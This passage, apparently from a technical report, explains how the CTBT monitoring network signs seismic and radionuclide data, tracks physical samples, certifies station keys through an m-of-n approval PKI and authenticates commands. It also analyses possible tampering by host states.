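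Recipients therefore have to check the status bits as well as the signature. The unit in one of Güralp's examples had apparently never received a satellite signal. It had three clock warnings set and gave a date in 1989 for its last synchronisation, but it still produced well-formed subframes. A cryptographic card would have given those subframes valid signatures despite the warnings.

The tamper bits work in a similar way. Nanometrics suggests wiring a switch to give 0 volts when closed and 5 volts when open. If the scaled reading goes above 1 at any time during the ten seconds, the equipment sets a bit in the subframe. Güralp's version has separate bits for an open equipment housing, an open digitiser, an open vault door, a broken authentication seal and equipment that has moved. Because these bits are in the signed part of the data, nobody can clear a warning on the way to Vienna without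 invalidating the signature.

Someone with access to the equipment's settings could prevent the warning from ever appearing. In both products, an operator chooses which input controls which bit, and in Nanometrics' product the operator also chooses the scale. If someone linked the vault door's bit to an unused input, the equipment would sign data reporting that the door was closed even when it was open.

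### Signing at the digitiser or at the station computer

CD-1.1 lets equipment sign each channel's subframe, the whole frame, or both. Nanometrics' digitisers sign the subframes, and its station software can add a second signature to the frame. The choice matters most if an attacker gets between the digitiser and the station computer, for example by connecting a device to the cable.

| What the attacker does | If the digitiser signs | If only the station computer signs |
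|---|---|---|
| Changes some samples | The signature fails | Vienna receives false data with a valid signature |
| Substitutes old data with a new time | The signature fails | Vienna receives false data with a valid signature |
| Removes a block | Vienna sees a gap | The attacker can fill the gap with invented data |

The station computer is also more exposed than the digitiser, because people log in to it, update its software and connect it to networks. At most stations, these people work for an institution of the host state. If the digitiser has already signed the data, the computer can still delay or lose them but cannot edit them undetected.

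Unlike a subframe signature, a signature on a whole frame covers the sequence number and the selection of channels, so an attacker on the satellite link could not drop one channel from a frame without invalidating the signature. But channels arrive late so often that a missing one is weak evidence of tampering.

Frame signatures also do not last as long as subframe signatures. At the centre of an array, Güralp's equipment can accept complete frames from each sensor site and combine all their subframes into one new frame, which does not carry the original frame signatures. The subframes are unchanged, so their signatures can still be verified in Vienna, at a national data centre or in an archive years later. This is probably the best reason to sign the subframes, since a government that accuses another of a test will want to show evidence traceable to the instrument.

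*Seismic Data Acquisition System (SDAS) Component Evaluation* (Kromer, Harris and Townsend, 2002) summarised ten of the Commission's early requirements. Stations had to sign all data at the sensor site, and to digitise and sign them inside an enclosure that detects tampering. They also had to calculate the signatures on a dedicated device that would show signs of tampering.

"At the sensor site" can be interpreted in more than one way. In one typical Güralp installation, the digitiser sends its data over a serial or network link to a second box, which forms the subframes and can sign them. This is nearly as good as signing inside the digitiser if both boxes are in the same sealed enclosure, but if the link runs across a field, the attacks in the right-hand column of the table become possible again.

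### Remote sensors, boreholes and deep water

Signing data at every sensor in an array is expensive. An array with 20 separate sensor sites would need 20 cryptographic cards, 20 keys with certificates and 20 secure enclosures, often in places with little power and no staff. Signing at the station computer would require only one of each. Every card in the field is also another part that can fail and interrupt the data.

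Seismologists often install instruments at the bottom of boreholes because it is quieter there. But boreholes are narrow, satellite signals do not reach the bottom, and a technician may have to pull up the whole instrument to replace a card. The US Air Force system that Kromer and colleagues tested used two separate devices, a digitiser in the borehole and an authenticator that signed the digitised data. Signatures cannot protect the cable between such devices, so the station has to rely on alarms at the wellhead and other physical protection.

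Electronics installed near a sensitive instrument can also add noise. Kromer and colleagues measured the digitisers first at Sandia's test site and then in a field installation with the other sensor-site equipment. In the version that recorded rapid vibrations, the digitiser's own noise rose from less than 0.95 counts to as much as 1.77, where one count is the smallest step it can record. The noise hardly changed in the version for a wider range of vibrations. They did not attribute the increase to the authenticator in particular, and they expected natural ground vibrations to mask the most conspicuous interference. But they thought the digitiser for rapid vibrations might already need a different amplifier at quiet sites.

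Manufacturers later combined the two functions. Hart and Rembold, also at Sandia, tested a Geotech borehole recording system while its cryptographic card was signing data. Such a system removes the unprotected cable, but a failed card is still hard to reach because it sits at the bottom of the borehole.

Underwater microphones, or hydrophones, are harder to reach than anything in a borehole. They hang in deep water at the end of a long cable, and replacing a card there would require a ship. If the operator signs the data on shore, the data is unsigned while it travels through the cable, but tampering with the cable at sea would be difficult and conspicuous. The building where the cable comes ashore is the main concern, because it is on the host's territory and people can enter it.

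### Where to keep the private key

The simplest way to store a private key is in a file on the station computer. This needs no special equipment, and the operator can easily replace the key or the signing software. But anyone who gains control of the computer can copy the file without leaving evidence, then sign fake data anywhere until somebody revokes the certificate.

The Commission's requirements ruled this out. According to Kromer and colleagues, the signing device had to generate its own keys and disclose only the public one. The Commission also strongly recommended a plug-in card certified to Level 2 of FIPS 140-1, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. Level 2 requires the device to show evidence of physical tampering.

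Nanometrics and Güralp both used cards of this general kind. Güralp's manual describes one that holds up to 19 key pairs, so an operator can prepare a new key while the old one is still in use. Because the private key cannot leave the card, a thief would have to steal the card itself, which would stop the station from signing data.

A card signs whatever hash the equipment gives it, so this arrangement falls short of the "complete security" that Nanometrics claims. An intruder who controls the equipment and can log in to the card can submit the hash of an invented recording and receive a valid signature without copying the key. The hardware is still a real improvement because it limits a forger to signing at the station while they have access, but the software and the enclosure around the card must also be trustworthy.

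Hardware is also slower to update. Kromer and colleagues described requirements for DSA with 1,024-bit public keys and the hash function SHA-1. By 2014, the Sandia slides in *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* listed ECDSA and the newer SHA-2 family. ECDSA follows the same steps as DSA but does its arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve, which allows much shorter keys for the same strength. A station that keeps its key in a file could switch by installing new software, but if the key is on a card that does not support the new method, someone has to bring a new card to the station.

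### Sandia's demonstrations and tests

In the late 1990s it was not obvious that authentication would work at existing stations, many of which were older than the treaty. Sandia carried out three demonstrations, which Draelos, Harris and colleagues reported in *Data surety demonstrations* (1998). One added authentication hardware to existing equipment, another built it into a new system, and the third showed how to manage the keys for signing data and commands. The aim was to increase trust in the data at low cost. The demonstrations established that the approach was feasible, but equipment can sign correctly for years and still be easy to subvert.

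In 2000, Herrington and colleagues called implementing authentication correctly at stations "problematic", at least partly because station operators and manufacturers had been unable to get detailed specifications from the Commission's staff. The demonstrations had helped clarify what the equipment needed to do, and suitable products were on the market by then.

Sandia wrote its own receiving software to check the signatures and used it to help prepare PS47, a primary seismic station at Mina, Nevada, for certification. Its staff also rehearsed the Commission's inspections of US stations by cutting the power, restarting systems, removing the satellite timing signal, and checking that stations stored data during a communications failure and sent them afterwards. Herrington and colleagues stressed that trust in the data depends on access to the station and the design of the whole system, as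 well as on a good authentication device.

In the 2002 tests of the Air Force equipment, the signatures worked, but other parts of the system's security remained uncertain. The authenticator produced correct CD-1.1 frames, and Sandia's software verified them with the station's public key. The device also detected when somebody opened its case. But Sandia did not have the hardware to test the external alarms, such as the one on the wellhead, or the software to test whether the station would reject unsigned commands. The design review was unfinished for lack of documentation. Although the card inside the authenticator was certified, the testers had not yet confirmed that the authenticator used it securely. They had also found a bug in the procedure for changing keys, which they understood the supplier had since fixed.

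### What happens when a signature fails

If authentication is switched on and the signing card stops working, Güralp's equipment sends nothing until it can sign again. An attacker therefore cannot make a station send unsigned data to Vienna by disabling the card. However, a broken card or an operator who deletes the wrong key can stop a station from sending data even though its sensors are working.

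The IDC leaves data with a failed signature out of event detection, but a failure does not prove tampering. The recipient might have the wrong certificate, or software on the route might have rebuilt a subframe incorrectly. The pattern of failures can help identify the cause. If every channel at a station fails from the moment the station changes its key, the certificate is probably the cause. A few failures on one channel during an interesting seismic event would be much more suspicious.

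The automatic procedure for resending lost frames may not replace a frame with a bad signature, because it looks for missing sequence numbers and the frame can still arrive with the right number. If a receiver acknowledges the frame before checking the signature, the station will treat it as delivered. A good copy may remain in the station's store, but somebody has to notice the failure and request the copy within days or weeks.

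Güralp's receiving software, which can run at the centre of an array, passes signatures on without verifying them. Its log display shows a green mark for each signed subframe. The mark means only that a signature is present, but an operator could mistake it for confirmation that the signature is valid. A national data centre using this software would need a separate program to verify the data.

In 1999 Sandia's *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* described authentication as a requirement for certifying a station. At the end of 2025, the Commission had certified 110 of the 121 planned stations that send waveform data continuously. If it applied the requirement consistently, most of these stations could sign their data when certified. The certification totals do not give the share that send valid signatures today, because a card can fail or a certificate can expire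 after certification. Herrington and colleagues compiled authentication statistics when they evaluated US stations, and similar statistics for the whole network would show that share.

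## How radionuclide measurements are signed and physical samples are tracked

A radionuclide station takes three days to turn an air sample into a result, and the result is small enough to send by e-mail. Continuous frames would be of little use, so the station signs individual messages. Unlike a seismic station, it also has a physical sample that someone else can measure again.

### From air to a spectrum

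At a station that monitors particles, a blower pulls air through a filter for 24 hours. The filter then sits for 24 hours while short-lived natural radioactivity decays, and spends a third day next to a detector, a germanium crystal that measures the energy of gamma rays. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. For example, iodine-131, a product of nuclear fission, produces a peak at 364.5 kiloelectronvolts.

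The equipment sorts the gamma rays by energy into at least 4,096 channels and counts the number in each. This table of counts, called the spectrum, takes up about 100 kilobytes, according to the slides *The CTBT IMS radionuclide network* (2021). The station sends an interim version every two hours during the count.

Software in Vienna then works out how much of an isotope was in the air. Leaving aside a correction for decay, the calculation is

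*C* = *N* / (*ε* × *I* × *t* × *V*)

Here *N* is the number of counts in the isotope's peak after subtracting the background, and *ε* is the detector's efficiency, the share of emitted gamma rays that it registers in the peak. *I* is the average number of these gamma rays emitted per decay, *t* is the counting time in seconds and *V* is the volume of air. Suppose a peak contains 640 counts, the efficiency is 5%, *I* is 0.8 and the count lasts 80,000 seconds. The filter then holds 0.2 becquerels of the isotope, or one decay every five seconds. If 20,000 cubic metres of air passed through the filter, the concentration was 10 millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre.

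Noble gas stations extract xenon from the air and measure its radioactivity in a small cell. They lose some of the air during processing, so they use the amount of stable xenon collected to calculate how much air the sample represents. Each cubic metre of air contains 0.087 cubic centimetres of xenon, so 1.74 cubic centimetres of xenon represent 20 cubic metres of air.

### The messages

Someone could falsify a result without altering the spectrum by changing the efficiency, the background or the air volume. The station therefore has to report all of these, and the International Data Centre's *Formats and Protocols for Messages* (2000) defines a separate message for each kind of measurement. "PHD" in the message names stands for pulse height data, the counts that make up a spectrum.

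| Message | What it contains |
|---|---|
| SAMPLEPHD | The sample's spectrum, with sampling and counting times, air volume and calibration |
| DETBKPHD | The detector's background, measured without a sample |
| GASBKPHD | The background from an emptied gas cell, which may retain traces of the previous sample |
| BLANKPHD | The spectrum of an unused filter |
| CALIBPHD | The spectrum of a source of known strength, used for calibration |
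| QCPHD | The spectrum of a check source, used for quality control |
| RMSSOH | State of health, including voltages, detector cooling and tamper sensors |
| MET | Weather at the station |
| ALERT messages | Problems with air flow, temperature, power or the system |

Each measurement has an identifier, and the message for a sample measurement lists the identifiers of the background measurements that analysts should use with it. A separate sample reference links the measurements to the physical sample. For noble gases, the message can also include the number of the archive bottle in which the station keeps the gas.

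### How to sign an e-mail

MIME is the standard that lets e-mails carry attachments, and S/MIME is an extension that can add digital signatures. The International Data Centre's *Formats and Protocols for Messages* (1999) explains how to put a monitoring message in a signed e-mail without changing the message's format. The station's software writes the message as text, including the spectrum and the information needed to interpret it. It then signs the text, attaches the signature and the station's certificate, and sends the e-mail.

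The signature covers the counts, the air volume, the calibration and the sampling dates. A data centre that forwards the message can wrap it in a second signature without altering the first, so the final recipient can still verify the station's signature.

Attaching the certificate is convenient, but a forger can also attach one. The recipient's software therefore has to check both that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that the signature matches it.

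S/MIME was the most widely used standard for signing messages, but it had to be adapted for use with DSA. The signature block must include a standard number, called an object identifier, that identifies the signing algorithm so that the recipient's software can perform the right calculation. Crawford and Chadwick explain that version 2 of S/MIME and PKCS #7, the standard behind its signature block, defined such an identifier only for RSA. The contractors, who were spread around the world, therefore had to agree on how to handle DSA signatures. They succeeded in laboratory tests with several tools, including an adapted version of OpenSSL.

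Station operators still manage these keys themselves. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* announced an April 2026 course to teach operators to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them in the radionuclide stations' software.

### The 1999 demonstration

Sandia tested message signing on the Radionuclide Aerosol Sampler/Analyzer (RASA), an automatic particle station developed by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another US government laboratory. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* reports that the engineers fitted the RASA with a Fortezza card, a cryptographic card developed by the US government. The RASA signed its data messages and sent them to a data centre, which verified them.

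Commands needed a different method because operators sent them to the RASA through a graphical program on a network, not by e-mail. The engineers added authentication to both the commands and the RASA's responses. They also used a remote command to change the RASA's key pair and retrieve the new public key. This could save a trip to a remote station, but the response carrying the new key needs authentication too. Otherwise an attacker could replace the key in transit, as the operator of an inspected facility could with Sandia's early electronic seals.

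In *Radionuclide Operational Research & Development*, Miley, Anderson and colleagues describe the version PNNL then developed for everyday use. They tested it for several days on two RASA stations at Hanford, in Washington state, and verified the signatures with the e-mail readers in two ordinary web browsers, Netscape and Internet Explorer. The test showed that the signatures worked under operating conditions. Because it used only self-signed certificates, which the station issues to itself, it did not show that a recipient who didn't already know a station's key could tell whose key had made a signature.

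If somebody removed the signing software, the RASA automatically went back to sending unsigned messages. Unlike Güralp's approach, this lets data continue to arrive during a fault, but it is safe only if the recipient treats a missing signature as a warning.

The card was in the RASA's control computer, so an intruder who controlled that computer could have submitted an invented spectrum for signing.

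### Tampering before the signature

Signed messages can travel quickly. Ansaranta, Ala-Heikkilä and Aarnio (2001), in *Comparison of radionuclide data analysis results*, found that 94% of Vienna's automatic results reached Finland's national data centre within ten minutes of the end of a count. That would have left little time to interfere with a message in transit, compared with the three days available to someone at the station.

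The simplest method is to keep the air away from the filter. A host could let clean air in through a hidden opening, or let some of the outside air bypass the filter. The station calculates the air volume by multiplying the average flow rate by the sampling time, so a flow meter that also measured the diverted air would make the concentration look too low. In the example above, if only half the air went through the filter, the peak would shrink to 320 counts and the concentration in the signed message would be half the true value.

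Other readings may reveal the problem. During a PNNL test, the filter material in a RASA ran out while the blower kept drawing air, and the motor heated up rapidly. The failure was clear when Miley and colleagues subtracted the incoming air temperature from the motor temperature and compared the result with a statistical forecast. They were looking for mechanical faults, but the same readings could expose some kinds of tampering. A careful host could avoid detection by keeping the airflow resistance roughly normal.

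A host could also swap the filter before the count. An unused filter would look suspicious because it would lack the natural beryllium-7 that ordinary air leaves on filters. A filter from the day before would be more convincing, but it would contain too little lead-212, another natural isotope, which loses about four-fifths of its activity in a day. The amount of lead-212 in the air also varies with the weather, so a low reading is weak evidence of a swap. If the host ran a second sampler upwind of the explosion and used that filter, the spectrum would probably look normal. The sample reference would not reveal the swap, since the host could put the expected label on the substitute filter.

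Motors move the RASA's filter from one stage to the next, which makes a swap harder. The station records how much current the motors draw, and an unusual reading may indicate a jam. But maintenance also produces unusual readings, which PNNL's researchers removed from their data as false failures. A person who opened the machine to change the filter might produce similar readings. Stations also send a message when an intrusion switch changes state, according to *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)*. The host's staff have legitimate reasons to open the door, so somebody has to compare these messages with the maintenance records.

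Alarms can be too sensitive. One RASA sent 600 alert e-mails in a weekend because its limits were so narrow that hot weather or a broken air conditioner could trigger them. The developers decided to widen the limits to catch only obvious problems, which also lets an intruder do more without triggering an alert.

A host could also hide a release by changing the calibration. If it reported an efficiency of 10% instead of the true 5%, the calculated concentration in the example would fall from 10 to 5 millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre. The format makes this harder by requiring at least three measured efficiency values, not points read off a fitted curve. A calibration message also gives the source's half-life and its activity on a given date, so analysts can calculate how strong the source should be now. With the false efficiency, the source would appear to have half its expected strength.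 To hide that discrepancy, the host would have to falsify the source's details or use a stronger source than it declared.

At noble gas stations, a host could similarly try to hide xenon by leaving some of the sample in the cell that should be empty for the background measurement. The measured background would then include that xenon, and analysts would subtract too much.

Researchers are also working on ways to detect tampering inside the detector system. LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 paper by Li, Vavrek and Peisert on differential fuzz testing of gamma spectrometers. In these tests, engineers give many varied inputs to systems that should respond alike, then look for differences in their responses.

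### Measuring the sample again

A certified laboratory can check a station's result by measuring the same filter with its own detector. To be sure it has the right filter, the laboratory needs a chain of custody, which records everyone who has held the sample and how they kept it secure. The sample reference links the filter to the station's signed message. The laboratory sends its findings to Vienna in a report that has its own message format.

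The station's and laboratory's results should agree after allowing for decay. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so if the station measured 0.2 becquerels, a laboratory that receives the filter 16 days later should find about 0.05. If it found ten times as much, the station's spectrum or calibration would be in doubt. If it found none, somebody might have exchanged the filter on the way.

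Smaller differences between station and laboratory measurements can have an innocent cause. When one decay produces two gamma rays, the detector may register them as one ray of higher energy, which removes counts from the expected peaks. This happens more often when the sample is close to the detector. Miley and colleagues measured 23% fewer gamma rays from lanthanum-140 when the source touched the detector than when it was 10 centimetres away. The effect is smaller in the RASA, where the filter wraps around the detector, but a station and a laboratory that position the sample differently still have to correct for it.

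Laboratories make mistakes too. Rozmaric, Nizamska and colleagues report in *Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network* that 95% of results in the Commission's annual particle tests over the last ten years passed. Inspectors visit each laboratory about every three years and usually find 10 to 20 things to correct.

Routine quality control is one of the two main reasons the Commission sends samples to laboratories. It accounted for 3,700 particle samples between January 2006 and July 2025, or about 190 a year. If each of the 73 certified stations produced one sample a day, they would produce more than 26,000 a year, so at that rate laboratories would check about one in 140.

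The second reason to send a sample to a laboratory is a suspicious result. The IDC sorts spectra into five levels, and level 5 means the sample may contain several isotopes from a nuclear explosion. Such a sample automatically goes to two laboratories, according to CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis*. Rozmaric and colleagues count 176 level 5 particle samples over the same period.

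Using two laboratories matters because each is also a national institution. Russia's belongs to its defence ministry, and the United Kingdom's is at AWE, which makes British nuclear warheads. A government accused of a test would have good reason to reject a finding that came only from a rival's weapons establishment.

Re-measurement works much better against a false alarm than against concealment. If a state invented a spectrum showing many fission products, the level 5 procedure would send the filter to two laboratories, so the state would also have to contaminate the filter convincingly. It could do this by releasing suitable material near the air intake, and the station and both laboratories would then correctly report what was on the filter. The best evidence against any resulting accusation would be wind data and the results from other stations.

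A state that wanted to hide a test would make its spectrum look ordinary, and an ordinary spectrum does not trigger the level 5 procedure. If the state falsified only the spectrum, the filter would still contain the evidence, but the chance of a routine check on that day's sample would be less than 1%. The Commission would need another reason to ask for the filter, such as a seismic signal or a detection in a neighbouring country. If the host had swapped the filter before the count, the laboratory would confirm the false result. The laboratories also have nothing to compare if a station sends neither data nor filters. Several stations in Russia stopped sending data in August 2019.

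Noble gas samples are harder to check because their radioactivity decays sooner. Xenon-133 has a half-life of just over five days, so after three weeks only about a sixteenth of it remains in the archive bottle. Laboratories analysed 149 noble gas samples between January 2019 and July 2025.

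## Who certifies the keys and who may command a station

Anyone who checks a signature from PS17 in Finland relies on whoever certified the station's public key. An attacker who got a false key certified as PS17's could forge the station's signatures without breaking DSA or opening the station.

The Commission certifies the keys for the test-ban stations through a public key infrastructure (PKI) that it runs itself and uses for commands to the stations as well as for data (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012, *CTBTO*). Craft had set out security and operational requirements for such a system in 1997 and proposed a complete design, with methods similar to those already used in industry. But a company can usually rely on its head office to issue certificates, whereas many governments would hesitate to rely on one office in Vienna.

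Crawford and Chadwick describe in detail how their unnamed organization dealt with this problem. Its choice of certificate software suggests that it was the Commission. The software came from Baltimore Technologies, a UK company whose flagship product was UniCERT, according to Finextra's *Baltimore sells core PKI business to beTrusted*. The Commission invited bids for a new PKI in April 2026, and the price form in CTBTO's *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026) includes the transfer of certificates issued by UniCERT. This is not proof, since Baltimore had more than 300 customers, but few of them can have been monitoring the oceans and the ground for governments, as this organization was.

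### Dividing a key or dividing a decision

The project began in early 1999. Its overriding principle was that no single person should be in charge of installing or operating any part of the system that trust depended on. The designers looked for models in international banking, where institutions that do not fully trust one another exchange messages worth large sums. Eight US and European financial institutions founded the company Identrus in April 1999 to provide trust in such transactions. One of the original participants, CertCo, specialised in threshold cryptography.

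Threshold cryptography lets any *m* of *n* people use a secret key together. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Somebody chooses the line *y* = 5 + 2*x* and gives each person one point on it, with *y* values of 7, 9 and 11 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The people holding the first two points can see that the line rises by 2 at each step, so *y* must be 5 at *x* = 0. One person alone can't recover the secret, because a line through a single point could have any value at *x* = 0. In threshold signature schemes, each participant uses their own share to do part of the calculation, so nobody ever has to reassemble the key.

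The designers did not divide the certificate authority's key in this way, partly because there was no practical threshold version of DSA and partly because the technique was young. Crawford and Chadwick cite a 1996 analysis by Langford that found serious flaws in some of the schemes then available. In one case, two dishonest participants could forge a signature even if the threshold was supposed to be much higher. In another, a participant could influence how the key was generated and learn all of it.

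The designers therefore divided the power to approve certificates among several people instead of dividing the certificate authority's private key. The authority's software issues a certificate only after *m* of *n* registration authority operators have approved the request. Baltimore's software suited this plan because it could require approval from several operators.

Under a threshold scheme, an intruder who broke into the authority's computer would get only one share of the key. The administrative scheme keeps the whole key on that computer, so an intruder who can use it does not need the operators' approval. The approval rule is therefore only as secure as the computer that enforces it. Crawford and Chadwick wanted nobody to be alone with a crucial component, and they wanted backups of the keys kept in several places. They also expected that operators might have to look after smart cards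 needed to run parts of the system.

### How a station gets its certificate

In the design that Crawford and Chadwick describe, a new station gets its certificate in five steps:

1. A team at the station generates the key pair.
2. If the team is satisfied with the process, observers on site send the public key to a key management centre in messages that they sign with their own keys.
3. The operators at the centre check these signatures and confirm that the observers were really at the station.
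4. If at least *m* of the *n* operators approve, the authority signs a certificate linking the public key to the station.
5. The authority publishes the certificate in a directory, where recipients can also find the list of revoked certificates.

A standard certificate request includes a signature made with the new private key, which proves that the requester has that key and that the public key arrived undamaged. Some of the equipment deep underground could not produce such a request, so people at the station read the bare public key from the device and vouched for it themselves. The designers had to adapt the certificate software to accept these keys, and in laboratory tests the method produced a valid certificate.

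Neither method proves where the private key is stored. An operator could generate a key pair on a laptop and request a certificate for the public key in the station's name. The staff in Vienna would see nothing wrong with the request. The operator could then pass the station's data through the laptop, edit them and sign them. The best protection is to have a witness watch the station's own signing device generate the key pair and check that the request contains the public key from that pair.

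A witness from outside the host state would be particularly useful because states choose many of the people who handle the keys. CTBTO asked signatories to nominate participants, through their permanent missions, for its April 2026 course for PKI operators. The course covered five models of digitiser from three manufacturers and the portal for PKI operators. CTBTO offered almost the same course in March 2025 and held an online version in 2022. None of the announcements mentions a witness, but the rules for key generation may still require one.

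The signing device could also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it generated the new private key internally. It would sign the statement with a separate key that its manufacturer installed in the factory. But both the recipients and the host would then have to trust the manufacturer.

### How many people would have to collude?

Crawford and Chadwick don't give values for *m* and *n*. Suppose three of seven operators must approve each certificate (*m* = 3, *n* = 7). An attacker would have to corrupt or deceive three operators to get a false certificate issued, and five to block a genuine one, because if only four refused, the other three could still approve it. In general, it takes *m* operators to issue a false certificate and *n* − *m* + 1 to block a genuine one.

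| Approvals required, out of seven | Operators needed to issue a false certificate | Operators needed to block a genuine one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

If all seven had to approve, one operator on holiday could delay every new key. Crawford and Chadwick wanted the lowest practical threshold that would not make the system depend on any one person.

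The protection looks strong if operators become corrupt independently of one another. If each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three of the seven are corrupt is only about 0.4%. But that calculation doesn't apply if three of them take instructions from the same government, which could then get a false certificate whenever it wanted. The organization tried to represent its member nations proportionally among its staff, but for this purpose it would be more important to ensure that no government could reach the threshold, even with its close allies.

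An attacker might not have to corrupt any of the operators. If the two observers who witness the generation of a station's key were both corrupt, they could sign messages containing a public key they had generated themselves, and seven honest operators would probably approve it because the observers' signatures were genuine. Raising the threshold from three operators to five would not prevent this. An administrator who could use the authority's private key directly would need no accomplices. Once that key was properly guarded, a third observer at the station might improve security more than several extra operators in Vienna.

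A false certificate alone would not deceive recipients for long. The real PS17 would keep sending data signed with its own key, so the attacker would also have to intercept or cut off those data. The station's staff might also notice a certificate in the directory they had never requested. Crawford and Chadwick also expected the states' own data centres to track failed signatures, which would make it harder for someone in Vienna to hide the failures.

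### Stolen and expired keys

Revoking the certificate for a stolen key stops the thief from passing off new data as genuine, but older data remains a problem. Suppose the theft happens on 3 March and the Commission discovers it on 20 March. Recipients will distrust data from the 17 days in between, but the thief could also forge a recording dated 10 February, before the theft, because they can put any time in a false recording before signing it.

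Recipients can therefore rely on the February data only if they can show that they had the data before the theft. The IDC's archive can help show this, but copies held by several states would be better evidence, because nobody in Vienna could alter them all.

Keys also have to be replaced at the end of their planned life. The organization set this to at least five years, assuming better technology would be available by then. Crawford and Chadwick describe a preliminary procedure in which the station generates a new key pair and signs the certificate request with its old key. This connects the new key to one recipients already trust. The station keeps using the old key until it receives the new certificate and permission to switch.

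Some equipment could not hold two key pairs at once and had to start using the new pair immediately. Recipients then could not verify the data until the new certificate arrived. If that took three days, each channel would accumulate 25,920 unverified ten-second blocks. Recipients could check the signatures later, but the IDC would have to decide whether to use the data in the meantime.

Signing the request with the old key is convenient, but it is unsafe if that key has been stolen, because the thief could use it to introduce their own. After a theft, somebody would have to visit the station and start again with witnesses.

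### Commands to the stations

Staff in Vienna can control some station equipment remotely and, according to Coyne and colleagues, use commands to calibrate seismic stations. In a typical calibration, the equipment feeds a known signal into the seismometer and compares the response with the expected one. The Commission requires the response to be accurate to within 5% in amplitude and five degrees in phase (how early or late the recorded wave is). Without calibration, analysts could misjudge the size of an explosion.

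The same command could help somebody hide an explosion. The artificial signal used in a calibration can mask real ground motion, so an attacker might order a calibration for when the seismic waves were due to arrive. The recording would be authentic and validly signed, and its status field would correctly report a calibration. Analysts would know the channel was unusable for those minutes, but they might not suspect an attack.

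A forged command to generate a new key pair could do more damage. The station would start signing with an uncertified key, and every signature would fail verification. In Crawford and Chadwick's design, the organization would then stop accepting the station's data as authentic until somebody visited the site. If the site was remote enough, an attacker could put the station out of action for weeks with one message. An attacker could also forge commands to change the sampling rate or turn off a channel at stations that accept them.

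Stations therefore need to authenticate commands much as Vienna authenticates data. The IDC signs the command and usually sends it by e-mail, although CD-1.1 also has frames for commands. A program at the station checks the signature, carries out the command and sends back a response. It has to check the signature before it does anything else, because otherwise a malformed message from a stranger could exploit a bug in it.

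A station should check more than the signature before it carries out a command. To stop an attacker from replaying an old command, the sender can include an expiry time and a number that the station accepts only once. The station also has to check that the signer is authorised to give the command, so it needs the certificates of everyone who may command it.

Keeping those certificates up to date is difficult at a remote station. If the Commission dismisses an employee and revokes their certificate on Monday, but the station does not update its certificate list until Friday, the former employee could still command the station for four days. Crawford and Chadwick acknowledged this problem and hoped that stations would eventually check each certificate over the network, which not all stations could do at the time.

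An attacker could also try to keep the station from learning about a revocation. Crawford and Chadwick thought that cutting the station's network link would be too conspicuous, because its data would stop arriving. But an attacker could block only the updates to the revocation list and let the data through. The station could protect itself by rejecting all commands when its list was too old. After a long communications failure, however, it would also reject the Commission's legitimate commands, perhaps when the Commission needed them to repair the station.

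The planned design required several people to issue the same command before a station obeyed it. This would have been the best protection against a dishonest employee, but the developers had not yet implemented it when Crawford and Chadwick wrote. Another rule limited how many stations one person could command, so a single employee could not stop the whole network from detecting tests.

Signed commands protect mainly against outsiders and people in Vienna. They do not protect the sensor, and a host can still stop a station from recording by turning off the power. But they can help a host defend itself against a false accusation. If someone in Vienna ordered a suspicious calibration, the station's copy of the command would show whose key had signed it.

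### What users thought of it

Around 2003, when Crawford and Chadwick were writing, a quarter to a third of the monitoring sites had digital signatures and were sending authenticated data. The signatures worked, but people found the system hard to understand and tiresome to use.

One of the two authors had trained staff and users, and found it difficult to explain public-key cryptography to many of them. In interviews, people who understood the system were satisfied that it worked, but they found the software cumbersome and disliked the extra procedures and computing power the system required. People who did not understand it tended to think it was more trouble than it was worth. These findings are only a rough guide, because the authors had been involved in the project and their surveys of users were still under way.

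The complaints about computing power had a basis in the design, which required the data centre to verify a signature for every channel every few seconds. A network with 1,000 channels and ten-second blocks would produce 100 signatures a second, or 8.64 million a day. A modern computer could handle this easily, but it was a considerable load at the time, and the organization was still working out how much capacity it needed.

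The procedures may have been a bigger problem. Crawford and Chadwick thought that human error and equipment faults might threaten the system more than attacks. A procedure that needs many people creates many chances for mistakes, and at least six contractors around the world had helped to specify the technology. An operator who finds the procedure pointless is more likely to approve a request without checking it, which would reduce a three-person approval to one person's.

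Crawford and Chadwick called the system a qualified success. They concluded that it could not create trust among the participants by itself, because it depended on the many stations, nations and people already involved. This seems right, because a three-person rule is useful only if the organization can find three people whom different governments trust.

### Replacing the certificate system

Baltimore, the Commission's supplier, sold its core PKI business to beTrusted, another security company, for £5 million, and UniCERT later passed to other owners. In 2026, more than two decades after the project began, the Commission was still managing certificates issued by UniCERT.

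In its tender of 30 April 2026, CTBTO asked companies to design and install a new PKI, move the existing certificates to it and shut down the old one. The new system is to include hardware security modules, which store private keys and use them without releasing them. Bids were due on 28 May. The model contract requires the contractor to finish the new system by 31 October 2026 and to support it until the end of 2031, with three optional one-year extensions. The October deadline does not cover the transfer of existing certificates, which could take longer.

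The transfer is delicate because everyone who checks signatures has to start trusting a new authority. The old authority could sign a certificate for the new one, which would save sending people to every station. But anyone who had secretly obtained the old authority's key could also sign a certificate for an authority of their own. The Commission could instead deliver the new public key through separate channels, such as diplomatic missions and maintenance visits. It also has to keep the old certificates and revocation lists after it shuts down the old system, because governments may want to check a signature from 2005.

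The new contractor will provide round-the-clock incident response, plan for disasters and operate the web portal. These tasks could give its employees considerable access to the system. The Commission limits the risk by accepting only services from signatory states, but this does not ensure that several people control each important operation. If the principle of 1999 still applies, it must also apply to the contractor's staff.

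Outsiders cannot tell whether it does, because the Commission gives the technical requirements only to bidders who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The Commission has good reason not to publish details that would help an attacker, but the algorithms and the number of approvals should not need to be secret. Crawford and Chadwick describe an organization that wanted its authentication system to be as open to scrutiny as possible.

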